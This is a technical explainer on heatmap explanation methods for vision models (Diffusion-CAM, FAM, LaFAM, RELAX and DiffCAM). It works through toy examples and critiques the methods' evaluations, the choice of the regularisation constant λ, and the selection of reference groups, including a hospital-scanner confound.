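On 40,504 captioned COCO pictures, the overlap between Diffusion-CAM's maps and human outlines of objects was 30.1%, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM and 20.0% for LLaVA-CAM, an earlier method for left-to-right models. On GranDf, a set of 1,000 pictures, Diffusion-CAM reached 28.4%, and the best of the other methods reached 20.4%.

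But without the four cleaning steps, Diffusion-CAM's overlap on COCO was 20.1%, almost the same as Grad-CAM's. The first step alone raised it to 25.9% and the fourth alone to 24.1%. The other two added about one percentage point each. The cleaning steps therefore account for the whole gain, and none of them tests how a region affects the answer. Zuo and colleagues call the explanations faithful, but they evaluated only how well the maps match objects.

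The usual advice for convolutional networks, to take the last layer, fails for the model Zuo and colleagues tested. When they took the gradient at layer 10, the map was 2.58 times as bright inside the objects as outside. At layer 29 the ratio was 1.03, so the objects hardly stood out. They attribute this to image information spreading out and losing influence in deeper layers.

For abstract words such as "love" or "atmosphere", the method's highlights spread over the whole scene. Zuo and colleagues regard this as another limitation, although a diffuse map could be correct if the answer depends on the whole picture.

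### Another image as the target

A bare encoder has no prompt, classifier or answer, but it can always process a second image. If r is the embedding of that image, then

z·r = r₁z₁ + r₂z₂ + r₃z₃ + …

This is the formula of a linear classifier with weights r. After average pooling, everything said about the original CAM also applies here. The channel weights are the entries of r, and the mean of the map equals the inner product.

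In the bird example, suppose the second picture shows the same species without a branch and has the embedding (2, 1, 0). With the dot product as the target, the map has 8 and 12 in its top row and zeros below, and its mean is 5, which equals z·r. With the cosine as the target, the bottom cells become negative, because the branch turns the first picture's embedding away from the second's. The branch therefore has no effect or counts against a match, depending on which of these two common similarity measures is used.

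Feature Activation Map (FAM) uses this kind of similarity but calculates its weights without a gradient. The contribution of channel k to the cosine is zₖrₖ divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. FAM divides each contribution by the total similarity and, if there are several reference images, averages the results across them. It then rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as channel weights.

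Like Ablation-CAM, FAM counts the activation twice, because the contribution already contains zₖ. In the bird example, the top row is 4 and 5, so the cell containing only the body looks brighter than in the exact decomposition (0.80 of the maximum instead of 0.67).

The rescaling causes a further problem when some contributions are negative. If four channels contribute 0.6, 0.6, 0 and −0.2, their weights become 1, 1, 0.25 and 0. The channel that contributed nothing to the similarity now adds to the map, and the one that reduced it is left out. Negative contributions can arise in the models that Liao and colleagues tested, because some use an activation function that allows negative values and others pass the embedding through an additional linear layer before comparing images.

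Liao and colleagues applied FAM to ten networks in three settings and considered only correct predictions. They measured localisation as the overlap between a box drawn from the map and a box drawn by a human.

| Setting | Networks | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species unseen in training, one example each (CUB) | 5 | 43–50% |
| ImageNet, vote among the 200 most similar training images | 3 (two of them NPID, one MoCo) | 53–54% |
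| Image search on unseen bird species (CUB) | 2 | 52% |

They also examined some wrong predictions by NPID, another encoder trained without labels. The network classified one picture labelled "broccoli" as a bell pepper, and the map highlighted a bell pepper in that picture.

These results show that a model without a classifier can have a CAM. Liao and colleagues did not compare FAM's weights with anything else, however, so the results do not show that those weights are a good choice. The obvious test would have been Grad-CAM applied to the same similarity, which would have worked on all ten networks because each computes the similarity in differentiable steps.

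Details of a single reference image, such as its background, affect the map. CDAM can instead use the average embedding of several images. Brocki and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 30 ImageNet pictures of a hammer and used the inner product with this average as the target. On a picture of several tools, the map highlighted the hammer and also the wooden handles of the screwdrivers. In another picture, part of an elephant's trunk counted against "African elephant" and in favour of "zebra", possibly because of its wrinkles. The target can also subtract the similarity to a second set of images, as contrastive corpus attribution does.

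### The embedding itself

Without a second image, one could differentiate a single coordinate of the embedding, but the coordinates have no assigned meanings, so there is no principled way to choose one. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, examined models trained to give each coordinate a separate meaning. How well the training separated the coordinates seemed unrelated to how easily a person could interpret the coordinates' heatmaps.

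Their solution is to use all the coordinates at once and weight each by its own value. They first describe the idea for a classifier, where one can make a heatmap for every class and average the maps according to the class probabilities. If the heatmap method is linear in the score, the average equals a single map of the weighted sum of the scores. For an encoder, the same step gives the target

g = z₀·z

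The copy z₀ stays fixed, and only z changes with the image. Coordinates equal to zero contribute nothing, and large ones contribute the most.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that if a method's importance values add up to the score, apart from a constant, then those of its label-free version add up to the squared length of the embedding, again apart from a constant. Before ReLU, Grad-CAM is linear in the score, so it can use the label-free target directly. In the bird example, the channel weights equal the embedding, (2, 1, 2), and the mean of the map is 9, the embedding's squared length.

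Replacing the inner product with a cosine would not work. The cosine of an embedding with itself is 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank.

LaFAM drops the weights altogether. It averages the feature maps of a chosen layer, then rescales and enlarges the result. Karjauv and Albayrak present it as an alternative to methods that need a score. For an embedding produced by average pooling, however, it is identical to Grad-CAM with the mean of the embedding's coordinates as its target. The table compares these choices on the bird, with values before ReLU and on the scale of the original CAM.

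| Target | Channel weights | Top left | Top right | Each bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of class a | 3, 2, 0 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Inner product with the second picture | 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Cosine with the second picture | 0.13, 0.07, −0.17 | 0.53 | 0.80 | −0.66 |
| Inner product with itself | 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Cosine with itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the coordinates (LaFAM) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

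The branch is as prominent as the bird's body in the two usable maps of the embedding itself. This is correct because both make up equal parts of the embedding, but it is little help to a user interested in the bird. Min-max rescaling makes this worse by setting the three equal cells to zero, leaving only the top right cell visible.

Karjauv and Albayrak tested LaFAM on 11,294 ImageNet pictures, each with outlines of a single kind of object. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map fell on the object. SimCLR and SwAV are encoders trained without labels, and RELAX is the masking method that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose.

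| Network | LaFAM | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.1% | 88.3% (RELAX) |
| SwAV | 89.9% | 85.5% (RELAX) |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 90.7% | 94.0% (Grad-CAM) |

The last row matters most for judging the method. LaFAM uses no information about the predicted class, yet its result is within four points of Grad-CAM's. On 753 pictures from PASCAL VOC it scored slightly higher, 91.2% against 90.8%. The test therefore mostly measures whether a map finds the main object, so a good result is weak evidence that the map explains anything about the output.

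Karjauv and Albayrak also show misclassified pictures in which LaFAM highlights the labelled object while Grad-CAM highlights something else. They count this in LaFAM's favour. But if the network predicted the wrong class because of the region Grad-CAM highlights, Grad-CAM's map explains the error better.

RELAX avoids gradients by hiding random parts of the image and recording how much the embedding changes. With N masks, the importance of a pixel is

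R = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ mₙ

where sₙ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the full image and the image under mask n, and mₙ is between 0 (pixel hidden) and 1 (pixel visible). A pixel scores highly if the embedding stays similar whenever the pixel is visible. The cosine works here because hiding a large region is not a small change. RELAX needs no access to the inside of the model, so it also works on transformers and on hand-designed image features.

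Wickstrøm and colleagues add a second map that shows how much the similarity varies from mask to mask at each pixel. One version of the method removes the pixels where this variation is large. In one picture with two birds, the maps for three encoders all marked the bird in front with low uncertainty but differed on the one in the background.

Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error at a pixel below 0.01 with 99% probability, but their theorem requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000, it guarantees an error below about 0.03 at the same probability.

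Such an error can be larger than the differences between parts of the picture. Suppose that hiding a quarter of the bird picture sets the matching cell of every feature map to zero, and that all 16 combinations of hidden quarters are equally likely. The exact RELAX values are then 0.444 and 0.452 in the top row and 0.440 in both bottom cells. They differ by at most 0.012, which is less than half the error bound. Real pictures can have a wider range, and the actual error is usually smaller than the bound, but rescaling amplifies any noise along with the signal.

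This may be partly why Karjauv and Albayrak found RELAX noisy. They used only 2,048 masks and acknowledge that more masks and smaller hidden areas would improve it but require more computation. LaFAM needs a single forward pass.

*A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) trained an encoder to find similar CT images of the liver and used RELAX to show which parts of an image shaped its embedding. The researchers chose RELAX because standard methods need a classification or similarity score, but image search does produce a similarity between the query and each image it returns. A doctor who wants to know why the system returned a particular scan needs a map of that similarity, because a region can strongly shape the query's embedding but have no counterpart in the returned scan.

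## Building a map from reference examples: DiffCAM

DiffCAM explains how one image differs from a group of others. The user picks a target image and a reference group, such as the training images of another class, and passes them through the same encoder. The method finds the channel weights that separate the target from the group most clearly, then uses them in a weighted sum of the target's feature maps. It doesn't need a class score, so Li and colleagues apply it to DINO and MoCo as well as to ordinary classifiers.

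### The procedure

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the target image through the encoder, store the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and average each one to get the embedding z. Do the same for the n reference images to get their embeddings r₁ to rₙ.
2. Average the reference embeddings to get their mean, μ.
3. Compute the scatter matrix S = Σᵢ (rᵢ − μ)(rᵢ − μ)ᵀ. It has one row and one column per channel. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one channel's squared deviations from its mean, and the other entries record how two channels vary together.
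4. Add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry, which gives S + λI, and solve for the weights: w = (S + λI)⁻¹(z − μ).
5. Sum the target's feature maps with these weights: M = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ.

The table applies the first four steps to the bird on the branch, with four reference pictures of other birds and λ = 0. No two channels vary together in these pictures, so the off-diagonal entries of S are zero, and step 4 just divides each difference by the channel's spread.

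| | Body colour | Wing mark | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean μ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target z | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference z − μ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spread (diagonal of S) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Weight w | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The map has 0 and 2 in the top row and 1 in both bottom cells, so the wing mark is brightest. The branch differs more from the reference mean than the wing mark does, but it also varies more among the references, so it gets less weight. Body colour matches the mean and gets no weight.

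The branch appears in this map even though the classifier ignores it when scoring classes a and b. DiffCAM's weights come from the encoder and the pictures, so a bright region shows where the encoder's description of the target is unusual. It doesn't show that a classifier used the region. If the model has class scores, the user can check whether it did by multiplying each channel's difference from the mean by the classifier's own weights. With the a − b weights of (0, 3, 0), the result is 1.5 for the wing mark and zero for the other two channels.

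### Where the weights come from

Any set of weights w turns an embedding into a single number, w·z, which is the embedding's position along the direction w. Li and colleagues want a direction along which the target is far from the reference mean while the references stay close together. They therefore maximise the ratio

J(w) = (w·z − w·μ)² / Σᵢ (w·rᵢ − w·μ)²

Write d for the difference z − μ. The top of the ratio is (w·d)², and the bottom is wᵀSw. At the maximum the derivative is zero, and the quotient rule gives

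(wᵀSw)(w·d) d = (w·d)² Sw

Everything in brackets is a number, so Sw must be a multiple of d. The best w is therefore a multiple of S⁻¹d, as Li and colleagues conclude in their supplement. The ratio doesn't determine the length of w, because doubling w multiplies both the numerator and denominator by four. The supplement uses λ for the value of the ratio, which is unrelated to the λ added in step 4.

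For the bird, the best direction gives a ratio of 0.5. The wing mark alone and the branch alone each give 0.25, and using the plain difference (0, 0.5, 1) as the weights gives 0.37.

The ratio does not determine the sign either, since w and −w give the same value. The sign matters because using −w would turn every bright cell in the heatmap dark. The formula S⁻¹(z − μ) gives the sign that places the target above the reference mean. In simple cases, such as the bird, a channel then has a positive weight if the target has more of the feature than the references do, and a negative weight if it has less.

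### The failing student again

The student from the earlier example has 70 in writing and 30 in reading, and the students who passed average 70 in both. Suppose each subject has a variance of 100 among those who passed. The calculation below uses the covariance matrix, which is S divided by the number of students, so that the numbers don't depend on group size. This rescales w but doesn't change its direction.

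| | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the Pass average | 0 | −40 |
| Weight, no correlation between subjects | 0 | −0.4 |
| Weight, correlation of 0.6 | 0.375 | −0.625 |

If reading and writing scores are uncorrelated, DiffCAM gives the answer that Li and colleagues want, attributing the difference to reading alone. But the two scores are normally correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, DiffCAM gives writing more than half as much weight as reading, even though the student's writing is exactly average.

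This happens because the inverse of the covariance matrix compares each score with what the other scores would predict. Among students who passed, a reading score of 30 predicts a writing score of about 46, which is 70 minus 0.6 times 40. This student has 70, or 24 more than predicted. Dividing 24 by the variance left after the prediction, 64, gives the weight of 0.375. So the weight for writing is correct, but only as a measure of how unusual the student's writing is for someone who reads this badly.

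Combinations of the scores are easier to interpret here than the scores themselves. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) makes this point for linear discriminants in general, where a decorrelated feature's contribution to classification is easier to quantify than a raw feature's. For the student, the sum of the two scores and the gap between them are uncorrelated. The student's sum is 40 below average, with a variance of 320, and the gap is 40 points, with a variance of 80. Dividing each squared distance by its variance gives 5 for the sum and 20 for the gap, so the student differs from the Pass group mostly because their reading lags behind their writing. A heatmap cannot show this directly because it needs one weight for each channel.

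The writing score is a suppressor variable here because it cancels out the general ability that both scores reflect. DiffCAM doesn't use the classifier's weights, but it still has this problem.

### A distance in place of a class score

This weight vector is the linear discriminant that R. A. Fisher proposed in 1936 and statisticians have used since. It is the direction that maximises the variation between two groups relative to the variation within them. For groups with means μ₁ and μ₀ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, it is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). In DiffCAM, one group is a single image, which has no variation within it as a group, so Σ is estimated from the reference group alone. *Dense Semantic Correspondence where Every Pixel is a Classifier* (2015) gives the usual justification, which is that the larger group's covariance is a good approximation to the shared one when the other group is much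 smaller.

In computer vision, *Discriminative Decorrelation for Clustering and Classification* (Hariharan, Malik and Ramanan, 2012) had also used the single-image version to build object detectors from HOG features, which record the directions of edges in each part of an image. In the paper's example, a bicycle stands in front of a fence whose strong edges dominate the features. Neighbouring edges along a contour are highly correlated in natural images, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ mostly removed the fence and kept the bicycle.

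*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) applied the same formula to a single query and searched a large database for the image patches with the highest w·r. Even when the best matches showed the wrong object, they shared visible structure with the query, and their average resembled the original picture. A DiffCAM user could likewise list the images that score highest along w to see what the direction responds to before making a heatmap.

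Fisher's discriminant also gives a boundary between the two groups. If they have the same covariance and are equally common, the boundary is perpendicular to w and runs halfway between their means. For the student without correlation, the boundary is at a reading score of 50, regardless of writing. With a correlation of 0.6, it is the line where reading equals 8 plus 0.6 times writing. DiffCAM in effect draws a new boundary from the data, so when Li and colleagues describe it as independent of decision boundaries, this is true only of the model's own boundary.

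The weights are also a gradient. Consider the squared distance of an embedding x from the reference mean, measured relative to the group's spread:

q(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Apart from a factor of n, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the group varies little. Its gradient is 2S⁻¹(x − μ), which equals 2w at the target. As with a class score, average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's channel weight is 2wₖ/Z. DiffCAM is therefore Grad-CAM with the distance q as its score, up to a constant that rescaling removes. The match is exact before ReLU, and it also holds with λ if q uses S + λI instead of S. Zuo and colleagues describe CAM methods in terms of which score they explain and how they weight the channels. DiffCAM uses a new score with the standard weighting.

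This makes DiffCAM easy to run with existing Grad-CAM software, since only the score has to change. The user computes μ and S in advance and attaches a function that returns q. The user also has to decide whether to keep the ReLU, which Li and colleagues' formula does not include.

With a single reference image r, the scatter matrix is zero and the weights reduce to (z − r)/λ. Up to the factor 1/λ, the map is then the map of the embedding itself minus the map of its similarity to r. The previous section calculated both maps for the bird, with weights (2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 0, 2), so only the branch remains, which is correct because the second picture showed the same species without a branch.

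The distance is worth reporting next to the map because rescaling makes the heatmap fully bright even as the target approaches the reference mean and the weights shrink towards zero. If S is invertible, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the references from their own mean averages exactly the number of channels. The student's value is 16 without correlation and 25 with it, against an average of 2 for the Pass group, so the student clearly differs from the group. The bird's value is 2, below the average of 3 for its four references. By this measure the bird is an ordinary member of the group, and there is little difference for its heatmap to explain.

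With few references, images outside the reference group always look more distant than those inside it. Leaving some images out of the group and measuring their distance too gives a fairer comparison.

### Too few references for the scatter matrix

In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues used a reference group of 100 embeddings. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels, S is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. But 100 points can vary around their mean in at most 99 independent directions, so the references have no spread in the other 1,949 or more. S therefore has no inverse, and dividing by zero spread makes the ratio J(w) infinite, so DiffCAM needs λ to produce a map.

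Li and colleagues describe λI as a small term that keeps the inverse stable. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a value for λ or links to code that would contain one. Two groups could therefore implement the method correctly from the paper and produce different heatmaps for the same image.

Splitting the difference z − μ along the main directions of variation in the reference group shows the effect of λ. The component along a direction with spread s is divided by s + λ, so if a direction has no spread, its component is divided by λ alone.

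As λ approaches zero, the components with no spread therefore dominate the others, and the weights become proportional to the part of z − μ that lies outside the references' 99 directions. The ratio was meant to give a graded weighting, but in this limit the directions in which the references vary get no weight, whether they vary a little or a lot, and every reference has exactly the same value of w·r. This limit also treats 1,949 directions as constant in the group, when many of them are constant only because the sample is small.

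As λ becomes very large, S stops mattering, and the weights approach the difference z − μ. If this difference pointed in a random direction, the references' 99 directions would contain only about 5% of its squared length, so the two extremes of λ would give almost the same map. The difference between real images is unlikely to be random, especially if the references were chosen for their similarity to the target, so the two maps will probably differ more.

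The bird example shows how the brightest region can move. The table gives the brightness of the wing mark and the branch after rescaling. The larger group repeats each of the four references ten times, so it has the same mean and variances as the original four.

| λ | 4 references: wing mark | 4 references: branch | 40 references: wing mark | 40 references: branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
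| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same λ has a weaker effect on the larger group because S is a sum over the references and grows with their number. Li and colleagues first define the spread as an average, but their ratio uses the sum. This makes no difference to the direction without λ, but once λ is added, changing the number of references also changes the strength of the regularisation. Setting λ to a fixed fraction of the average diagonal entry of S avoids this and also makes the result independent of the scale of the activations.

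Hariharan and colleagues had the same difficulty: even with 10,000 unlabelled images, their covariance matrix had no inverse, so they added 0.01 to its diagonal. That value suits their features and an averaged covariance, so there is no reason to copy it. Removing Σ⁻¹, which corresponds to a very large λ, reduced their average precision on a pedestrian detection task from 75.10% to below 10%. A support vector machine, which takes much longer to train, reached 79.66%. They note that the directions with the least variation are often the most discriminative, which favours a small λ, but these are also the directions estimated least accurately from 100 references.

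Their result shows that the plain difference makes a poor detector, but it may still make a good explanation. The earlier remedy for suppressor variables was to replace each weight with the covariance between that feature and the output. For DiffCAM's direction, these covariances are proportional to S multiplied by S⁻¹(z − μ), which is z − μ, the plain difference. For the student, this gives 0 for writing and −40 for reading, however strong the correlation. The choice of λ therefore affects what the weights show, since a small λ gives the weights that separate the target best and a large λ shows which channels actually differ.

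A practical approach is to compute the map with λ at 0.01, 1 and 100 times the average diagonal entry of S and see whether the bright region stays in place. A heatmap that changes completely across this range says more about λ than about the image. The calculation is cheap because it doesn't require the full matrix. If the columns of X are the references' deviations from their mean, then

w = (1/λ) [d − X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀd]

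and the matrix to invert is only 100 by 100. Very small values of λ also cause rounding problems. If λ is a hundred million times smaller than a diagonal entry, adding it in 32-bit arithmetic changes nothing.

Li and colleagues suggest computing S⁻¹ in advance from the training examples of a supervised model. This saves time, and if there are more training images than channels, it can also make S invertible. But S then describes the spread of the whole training set, including differences between classes. A wing mark that hardly varies within one species may vary a lot across all birds, so it would get too little weight in a comparison with that species.

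A matrix from an unrelated dataset is even riskier. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) found that a detector using the covariance of the wrong kind of images lost important discriminative information and kept irrelevant structure, so a scatter matrix from ImageNet would be a poor choice for explaining chest X-rays.

The 100 ImageNet references raise a related issue because each was the average embedding of a class. Averaging cancels most of the variation in pose, lighting and background found in individual photographs, so an ordinary background in a single photograph can look like something absent from the reference class.

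### Features that are missing

Like class maps, DiffCAM's heatmaps handle missing features poorly. When the subjects are uncorrelated, the weight vector correctly reflects the failing student's lack of reading skill. But step 5 multiplies that negative weight by the target's activation, which is low.

Suppose the two exam scores were channels that respond in different parts of an image. Without correlation, reading contributes −0.4 × 30 = −12 and writing contributes 0. A ReLU would leave the map blank, and min-max rescaling without a ReLU would be worse because it would highlight writing. With a correlation of 0.6, reading contributes −18.75 and writing 26.25, so both ways of displaying the map highlight writing, which is the result DiffCAM was designed to avoid.

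The same happens with the bird if a leaf covers its wing mark, which changes its embedding to (2, 0, 2). If the reference group is the same species, with mean (2, 1, 1) and the same spread as before, the weights are (0, −1, 0.25). The missing wing mark has the largest weight in magnitude and accounts for 80% of the squared distance from the group, but its map is zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to the heatmap. The heatmap is 0 in both top cells and 1 in both bottom cells, and a reader would conclude that the bird is unusual because of the branch.

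Subtracting the reference mean from the feature maps does not show where the wing mark is missing. It adds the same constant to every cell, here 0.75, which makes the mean of the map equal the squared distance q. The missing wing mark contributes 1 to each of the four cells, so the total includes its absence but the map does not locate it.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for heatmaps in general. They say that a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers a neuron's activation. A network can do this with a negative weight on the missing concept and a positive input from something else that keeps the neuron active. To see how common this is, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a network's last layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. On a ResNet-50,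 the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03 with a patch that the channel responded to least. On VGG-19, the values were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Channels that matter for a dog breed often seemed to encode the absence of features from similar breeds, although the evidence for this consists of examples.

The shortcut that a heatmap is supposed to reveal can also be the absence of something. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant case, had a coloured patch beside it. Penalising the patch's contribution to the benign score, a known technique, raised accuracy on pictures without patches from 51% to 77%. But the model still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. No heatmap of a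 malignant training picture could have shown this, since there was no patch to highlight. Penalising the patch's contribution to the malignant score as well raised accuracy to 81% on pictures without patches and 43% on malignant lesions with one.

Their remedy is to compute the map on images that do contain the missing concept, where it appears as negative evidence. This also works for DiffCAM if the user keeps the weights from the original comparison, reverses their sign, and applies them to the feature maps of a reference image. For the bird with the hidden wing, the reversed weights are (0, 1, −0.25). In the earlier picture, where the wing mark is visible, they give 4 in the top right cell, 0 in the top left and −1 in the bottom cells, so only the wing mark remains after ReLU. For a typical passing student and a correlation of 0.6, the reversed weights give 43.75 for reading and −26.25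 for writing, so reading stands out as it should.

Li and colleagues similarly define a counterfactual explanation as a pair of maps, one for the target class and one for the class it is compared with. The second map has to be on an image of the other class, so a DiffCAM figure that shows only the target image may be missing half of the explanation.

The signs of the weights cannot safely replace this second map. Hesse and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations often cannot distinguish the presence of one feature from the absence of another. With DiffCAM, a user can multiply each channel's weight by its difference from the reference mean to find how much the channel adds to the distance, then check the sign of the difference. For the correlated student, this gives 25 for reading and 0 for writing, and the reading difference is negative, so the student falls short in reading.

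Some absences do leave a trace in the target's own map. When Li and colleagues compared unusual handwritten zeros with the rest of their class, the heatmaps marked places where the loop was broken. Filters can respond to the line ends on either side of a gap, so the network may well have represented the gap as something present. A covered wing mark or a missing shadow on an X-ray may leave no comparable feature for filters to respond to.

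### The assumed linear layer

The only limitation Li and colleagues state is that DiffCAM assumes a linear classifier directly after the final feature layer. They say many modern networks have this design, and they leave other cases for future work.

None of the five steps uses a classifier, so computing a map does not require the assumption, but the assumption affects what the map means. With a linear layer, the class scores depend only on the channel means, so a difference between two embeddings could change those scores. In VGG-16, where position also matters, two images with identical channel means can get different scores, and DiffCAM would find no difference between them. With nonlinear layers, a large difference between embeddings can also have little effect on the score if it falls where the score has levelled off.

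Since the method can be read as a distance gradient, a user could extend it by measuring q in the last layer before the class scores and differentiating it back to the convolutional feature maps. The gradient may then vary from cell to cell, in which case HiResCAM's multiplication is more accurate than Grad-CAM's averaging. But this extension still needs testing, and because a ReLU passes no gradient back through an inactive unit, a feature missing from the target may drop out even earlier than before.

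Li and colleagues adapt DiffCAM to vision transformers by arranging the patch tokens in a grid and incorporating the class token, but they don't give a formula. If z is the average of the patch tokens, everything above still applies. If z is the class token, the weights describe how it differs from the class tokens of the references, and applying these weights to the patch tokens assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both kinds of token. Differentiating q with respect to the patch tokens that enter the last block would avoid that assumption.

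## Choosing the reference group

DiffCAM's formula takes a target image and a group of references, but no class or question. The user determines both by choosing the references. The table shows the main uses that Li and colleagues propose.

| Question | Reference group | What Li and colleagues used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this class? | Other classes, preferably similar ones | All other digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; the 100 nearest class averages in ImageNet | Pictures for MNIST, measurements for ImageNet |
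| Why not that class? | One rival class | A similar digit; a rival bird species | Pictures for digits, measurements for birds |
| What is unusual about this image? | Its own class | The training images of the digit 0 | Pictures only |
| What looks abnormal? | Healthy scans | Chest X-rays without the disease | Measurements |

### Which images, and how many

Comparing an image with every other class works when the classes are the ten digits. In a dataset as varied as ImageNet, most classes have little in common with the target, so Li and colleagues recommend using only similar ones. They averaged the embeddings of each class in advance and took the 100 averages closest to the target.

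The average closest to the target will often be that of its own class, and Li and colleagues do not mention removing it. In the bird example, suppose the four references are averages of other species, and we add the average of the bird's own species, (2, 1, 1), as a fifth. The target's difference in the wing mark falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the spread rises from 1 to 1.2, so its weight drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The branch's weight stays at 0.25, so its brightness in the heatmap rises from 50% to 75% of the wing mark's.

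The fifth reference therefore shifts the map from what is typical of the species towards what is specific to this photograph. With 100 references and 2,048 channels, the shift could be much larger, because the other averages may vary little in the direction that distinguishes the target's class. It is safer to remove the target's own class from the references first.

Using a single rival class as the reference group narrows the comparison. With images of zeros as references, the heatmap of a handwritten 9 marks the bottom of the digit. With timber wolves as references, the heatmap of an Eskimo dog marks the front legs and neck. Li and colleagues present these only as individual examples.

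The references should resemble the target in everything except the difference being studied. Li and colleagues tested deliberately biased groups on a photograph of an Airedale terrier and a cow. DiffCAM highlighted the dog when the references were water buffalo, and the cow when they were Lakeland terriers, a similar breed. They count both maps as correct, and the cow is an obvious difference between this photograph and pictures of Lakeland terriers. But it probably has little to do with why a classifier would choose one terrier breed over the other. Cropping the photograph to the dog would give a better comparison of the breeds.

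When the references come from the image's own class, the map can suggest why a model failed. The network had misread most of the unusual zeros from the previous section as sixes. Li and colleagues suspect that the errors came from broken loops, stray curves and dots, all of which the heatmaps marked. This is plausible but untested, since the weights contain no information about sixes. A map of the score for 6 minus the score for 0 would show whether the same strokes pushed the network towards 6.

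Accidentally leaving the target in its own reference group doesn't change the heatmap. It shortens the difference z − μ and adds spread, but the weights keep the same direction. But it reduces the target's distance from the group, so anyone who reports that distance should exclude the target.

The number of references needed depends on λ. With a large λ, only the group's average matters, and its error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so with 25 references the error in a channel's average is about a fifth of the variation between images. With a small λ, the scatter matrix matters too, and estimating it properly takes more references than there are channels. CUB has only about 30 training pictures per species, far too few for that. A simple check is to split the group at random and compare the maps from the two halves.

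With one reference image, every difference between the two pictures affects the heatmap. Li and colleagues show a photograph of a car in which the heatmap highlighted a bridge when they used a single reference, but highlighted the car when they used a larger group. They give no measurements for this comparison or for the biased groups. A single reference seems best suited to questions about a particular pair of images, such as a patient's scans before and after treatment.

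### Healthy scans from another scanner

Li and colleagues do not say how many healthy X-rays they used, and they did not test whether the healthy and diseased scans differed in other ways. Such differences can dominate the map.

Suppose the scanner at hospital A prints a small marker in the corner of every image, and the scanner at hospital B does not. One channel responds to cloudy patches in the lungs and another to the marker. A patient's scan from hospital A has a mean of 3 in the cloudiness channel and 2 in the marker channel. In healthy people, the cloudiness channel averages 1 on both scanners, with a variance of 1. The marker channel averages 2 on scanner A and 0 on scanner B, with a variance of 0.1 on each.

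The table shows the weights for three reference groups, calculated from the variances with λ = 0 and no correlation between channels. The last two columns show each weight multiplied by the patient's channel mean, which is the channel's contribution to the map's mean.

| Healthy references | Weight, cloudy patch | Weight, marker | Map, cloudy patch | Map, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from scanner B | 2 | 20 | 6 | 40 |
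| Half from each scanner | 2 | 0.91 | 6 | 1.8 |
| All from scanner A | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the top row, the patient differs from the references by 2 in both channels, but the marker gets ten times the weight. Dividing by the spread normally suppresses irrelevant variation, but here it makes the problem worse because a scanner leaves nearly the same traces on every image. The references therefore hardly vary in that channel, and even a small difference from them looks extreme. Differences in image contrast, cropping or the patient's position could have the same effect and be harder to recognise than a printed marker.

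The most direct way to detect the problem is to use a healthy scan from scanner A as the target and keep the references from scanner B. Nobody in this comparison is ill, so a bright region cannot be a sign of disease. With channel means of 1 and 2, the healthy scan gets weights of 0 and 20, and the map shows only the marker. The healthy scan's squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference group is 40, while the references average 2. The patient's squared distance is 44, so the illness adds only 4.

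Another check is to make the patient's map twice, once with healthy references from each scanner. A region that is bright in both maps is more likely to reflect disease than one that disappears in one of them. The final map should use references that match the patient's scanner and, where possible, age, sex and position. If hospital A has no healthy scans, using its scans of patients with other diseases would cancel the marker but add differences caused by those diseases.

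Matching the references also hides the marker from anyone auditing the classifier. If most of the training scans with pneumonia came from hospital A, the classifier may have learned to use the marker as a shortcut. DiffCAM's map with matched references would leave the marker out, and the map with references from scanner B would highlight it even if the classifier ignored it. To find out whether the classifier uses the marker, an auditor has to erase it and see whether the class scores change.

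### The bird-part test

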